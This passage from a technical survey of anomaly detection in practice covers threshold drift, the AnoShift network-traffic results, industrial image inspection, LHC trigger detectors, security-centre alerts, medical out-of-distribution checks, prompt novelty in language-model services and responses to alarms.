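A threshold set on last year's normal data may not suit this year's. Suppose normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution and drift raises all of them by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate now gives 12.6%. A threshold set for 0.0095% gives 0.062%, so a million normal inputs produce about 620 false alarms instead of 95. The false-alarm rate rises by a larger factor at the stricter threshold because that threshold is further out in the tail.

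Drift can also lower the scores. In *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026) simulated an accelerator run in which fewer collisions overlap as the beams weaken. They tested two triggers, one based on the total energy of particle jets and the other on an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Each began with a threshold that accepted one background event in 400. As the run went on, both triggers accepted fewer background events and a smaller share of the events physicists would want to keep.

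Emami and colleagues then adjusted the threshold after each batch, based on how far the alarm rate was from its target and how quickly that gap was changing. This kept the rate steady and recorded up to about 70% more of the wanted events than a fixed threshold did. A disadvantage is that a burst of real anomalies would also raise the alarm rate, and the method would respond by raising the threshold.

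No change of threshold helps if drift alters the ranking itself. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022), in *AnoShift*, tested this on ten years of network traffic from Kyoto University. The models trained on data from 2006 to 2010. The table gives AUROC in per cent on new data from the same years and from two later periods:

| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 92.7 | 87.0 | 34.5 |
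| LOF | 91.5 | 79.3 | 35.0 |
| Isolation forest | 86.1 | 75.3 | 27.2 |
| LUNAR | 85.8 | 49.0 | 28.2 |
| ECOD | 84.8 | 44.9 | 49.2 |
| BERT-style model | 84.5 | 86.1 | 28.2 |
| Autoencoder | 81.0 | 44.1 | 20.0 |

Deep SVDD would have looked reliable in a test on data from its training years, but by 2014 it mostly ranked normal traffic as more anomalous than attacks. Dragoi and colleagues found that normal traffic had by then become very different from the training data, while the new attacks resembled the old normal traffic. One likely cause is that DNS, the service that translates website names into addresses, grew from 4% of the traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

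The data come from 348 honeypots, machines set up to attract attackers, and 89.5% of the connections are anomalies. The results are good evidence that drift can reverse a ranking, but weak evidence of how many alarms an ordinary network would produce. The BERT-style model did slightly better in 2011–2013 than on data from its training years and declined only in the following two years, so three years of good results would not have ruled out the drop.

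### Drift and wrong labels in factory inspection

Conditions are more tightly controlled in factories than on networks, but Heckler-Kram and colleagues note that ageing lamps and stray light can still lead a detector to reject good products. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such changes on three collections of industrial images by applying one or two random changes to each test image, such as blur, noise, shadow or a slightly different camera angle.

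Besides AUROC, they used a measure from industry. It sets the threshold so that the detector misses 2% of defective parts, and gives the share of good parts that it clears. People would have to inspect the rest. The AUROC values come from the main paper and the shares of good parts from the supplement to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, all in per cent:

| Detector | AUROC, no drift | AUROC, drift | Good parts cleared, no drift | Good parts cleared, drift |
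|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 40.9 | 14.2 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 17.3 |
| Reverse Distillation | 90.7 | 48.6 | 44.7 | 2.0 |
| MSFlow | 87.9 | 53.6 | 38.4 | 5.2 |

Even without drift, a factory using PatchCore with a threshold set to miss 2% of defects would have to inspect 59% of its good parts by hand. Using images of 512 × 512 pixels instead of 256 × 256 reduces this to 40%. These figures are optimistic, because setting the threshold to miss exactly 2% of defects requires labelled defects.

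Methods with similar AUROC can differ greatly in this workload. One of the three collections, VAD, covers a single product with more than 20 types of real defect. PatchCore and MMR reach AUROCs of 88.0% and 87.6% on it, but PatchCore clears 16.5% of good parts and MMR clears 27.6%.

The artificial changes may be harsher than those in a typical factory. When Baitieva and colleagues tested detectors on the real changes of background, lighting and viewpoint in AeBAD-S, PatchCore's AUROC fell by less than 2 points, but another detector, GLASS, lost 17. The effect of drift therefore depends on both the change and the detector.

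Human inspectors can miss up to 25% of some types of defect, so a training set labelled "normal" may contain defective images. In the same study, replacing 16% of the normal training images with defective ones lowered PatchCore's AUROC from 89.2% to 84.7%. The AUROC of SimpleNet, which trains a classifier on artificially disturbed features, fell from 80.4% to 68.8%. Replacing 4% of the images lowered PatchCore's AUROC by only 2 points.

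In the supplement, the share of defective parts that PatchCore caught while rejecting 2% of good parts unexpectedly rose from 56.9% to 87.1% when 4% of the training images were defective. Baitieva and colleagues do not explain the increase. They took the defective training images from the test set, so the contaminated and clean runs used different test images, and comparing them does not isolate the effect of contamination.

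### Detectors in daily use

Evidence from deployed systems is more limited than evidence from benchmarks. The LHC runs anomaly detectors at a very large scale, but nobody can count the anomalies they miss. A four-year study of a security centre counts missed attacks, but the centre's alerts come from rules written in advance rather than anomaly detection. The medical studies use small samples or past records.

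CMS, one of the large particle physics experiments at the LHC, has run two anomaly detectors in its trigger since 2024. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes both. AXOL1TL is a variational autoencoder that scores reconstructed objects such as muons and jets of particles. CICADA scores the raw pattern of energy in the CMS detector. Both were trained on a random sample of collisions, with no examples of new physics.

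Collisions occur 40 million times a second. During 2024, the two detectors selected more than four billion events, and the events that no other trigger selected made up less than 1% of the total trigger rate. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) gives CICADA's budget for events that no other trigger selects as about 150 a second at its medium threshold, roughly one collision in 270,000. A similar trigger, GELATO, began operating at the ATLAS experiment in 2026.

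A false alarm here only takes up storage space, which makes the setting unusually favourable. A missed event is lost permanently, because the experiment discards every event that no trigger selects. Vami shows that known particles, including the Z boson, stand out clearly among the events AXOL1TL selected. This suggests that the selected data make physical sense, but it does not show that the trigger would catch an unknown particle. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that both detectors tend to give higher scores to events with many objects, so a new particle that left only a few might get a low score.

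Physicists have used five anomaly-detection methods to search data from 2016 to 2018 for new particles, keeping the 1% of events with the highest scores. None found a significant excess. In simulations, all five were more sensitive than a general search but less sensitive than one designed for the particular signal. Physicists have not yet searched the 2024 events for new particles that ordinary triggers would miss.

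**Network monitoring.** Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security centre of a supercomputing institute in Illinois in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* The centre's nine staff protect a network with more than 17,000 users. Between 2018 and 2022, its network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts, with 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Only about 0.01% related to successful attacks. Three successful attacks between 2020 and 2022 accounted for 1,114 alerts, of which 1,101 followed the compromise of a single database server.

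The network alerts also missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks. Account owners noticed two of these, and other people or tools found the rest. The monitor was better at detecting noisy behaviour after a break-in, such as scanning other machines, than at detecting the break-in itself or the theft of a small amount of data.

Most of the other alerts were either records of failed attacks (at least 27%) or "benign triggers" (49%), which correctly matched a rule but had a harmless explanation, such as the institute's own security scans. Security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most false positives to benign triggers. A more accurate novelty detector would not necessarily remove benign triggers, because a new internal scanner, for example, really is unfamiliar.

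Security operations centres differ in what they count as a correct alarm. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes one that monitors between one and ten million connections a day for its clients and reports an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded. Its rules raised over 28 million alerts at one client, a large educational institution.

Combining alerts can reduce the number that people have to read. Roelofs (2024) tested a model that combines weak signals from many alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. The model found all 592 known attacks with two false positives. Such a test can't reveal attacks that triggered no alert, like the four in Illinois. Yang and colleagues also found that their three most recent attacks produced unusually rare combinations of alerts. This suggests that novelty detection may work better on alerts than on raw traffic, though three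 attacks are too few to show it.

Medical diagnostic systems often receive images they were not designed for, according to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). The paper suggests that telling retinal photographs from other images may be fairly easy, so success at that task is weak evidence that a detector can handle subtler cases.

*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes a working interface that checks whether an uploaded image is a brain scan. The check was 99% accurate on 50 brain scans and 50 other images, with a false-positive rate of 2% (one scan out of 50). With so few scans, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The other images were photographs, X-rays and similar pictures, and did not include brain CT scans or damaged MRI scans, which would be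 harder to reject.

*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) tests a system that flags unusual decisions in the care of hospital patients. The share of correct alerts ranged from 25% for the weaker alerts to 66% for the stronger ones, while reported false-alert rates for existing clinical monitors are 86% to 99%. The test used past records, so it did not measure whether doctors would act on the alerts or tire of them. Many incorrect alerts arose because the system could not read written reports or follow a planned change of treatment.

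Hospitals may also learn of failures late. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) reports that hospitals check radiology software retrospectively by comparing its results with labels that radiologists add by hand.

### Prompts to language-model services

Large language models are trained on text about almost every common subject, so a prompt can be unusual for a service without being unfamiliar to the model. For example, a customer might ask a bank's assistant how to balance a chemical equation. The model's training data probably includes thousands of similar questions, but the bank's other customers have not sent any. To detect such prompts, an operator can compare each incoming prompt with recent traffic or with the service's stated purpose. A developer may instead want to find prompts unlike those used in safety tests, such as requests in a language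 the tests left out.

Each choice defines a different set of normal data and so produces different alarms. If the bank launches a new credit card, questions about it will be new compared with past traffic but within the assistant's purpose. Novelty is also a poor measure of harm. People may often phrase dangerous requests in ordinary words, while a harmless poem in a rare dialect gets a very high anomaly score.

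The main text benchmarks do not measure performance on such services. NLP-ADBench and AD-LLM use news, reviews and messages instead of logged prompts, so GPT-4o's high AUROC on AG News does not show its false-alarm rate on live traffic. To be 95% confident that this rate is below 0.01%, an operator would need to test about 30,000 normal prompts without a false alarm. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a service with 100 million prompts a day would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

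### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Benchmark anomalies are fixed, but an attacker can keep trying inputs until one gets through. If each attempt independently has a 95% chance of being caught, 20 attempts give an attacker a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds an input that works can use it again.

Attackers can also exploit what the system already treats as normal. In seven of the 11 successful attacks in Illinois, they broke in through existing user accounts. Researchers log in to that network from all over the world, so an attacker with a valid password can look like a researcher working abroad. A benchmark's detection rate is therefore better read as an upper estimate when someone has a reason to avoid detection.

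### Abstaining, referring, labelling and retraining

Abstaining, or refusing to process the input, is the quickest response to an alarm. In the example with a million inputs, the system would wrongly refuse 49,995. That may be acceptable if trying again is easy, as when someone uploads the wrong picture to a medical system, but it is harder to justify if the refusal blocks a payment.

Referring alarms to a person avoids many of these refusals but takes time. If each check takes three minutes, the 50,090 alarms would take about 2,500 hours. With the stricter false-positive rate of 0.0095% and the same detection rate, there would be 190 alarms, which would take less than ten hours. Referral is therefore practical mainly when the false-positive rate is low or there are few inputs.

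Checked alarms also provide labels, which can improve detection of anomalies like those already found. After the Illinois centre missed an attacker who was mining cryptocurrency on its computers, it wrote a new rule, which later caught an internal user mining there too. But labels collected this way cover only inputs that the detector flagged. In the example, the five missed inputs are among 949,905 unflagged normal ones, so a random sample of a few thousand would almost certainly contain none of the five.

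More labels do not always help. Baitieva and colleagues trained DevNet on VAD with 1,000 defective images, and it cleared only 12.5% of good parts. MMR, trained without any defective images, cleared more than twice as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DevNet, which could not use the same pretrained network as the other methods.

Retraining is the natural response when normal data change, and the alarm rate can help show when they have. A detector calibrated to 1% false alarms should flag about 100 of 10,000 normal inputs, give or take 10. If it flags 150, either the normal data have drifted or there are many more anomalies than usual, and someone has to inspect the inputs to find out which. Retraining without this check could make the detector treat anomalies as normal.

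The measured gains from retraining vary. Dragoi and colleagues trained a new model on each year's traffic while teaching it to match the previous year's model. This raised the AUROC by about 3 points on average compared with training on all the years together, far less than the drop caused by drift. Their training data stopped in 2010, so the experiment does not show how well a model updated every year until 2015 would have done.

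A small amount of checked data can help more in a factory. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses up to eight images of undamaged products from a new batch. At each image position, it finds the directions in which these products' features differ and removes them before the detector computes its score. This raised PatchCore's AUROC from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on AeBAD-S. On VisA, which has no deliberate drift, AUROC fell from 94.3% to 93.9%. Like Cao and colleagues' filter, the method can also remove evidence of defects.
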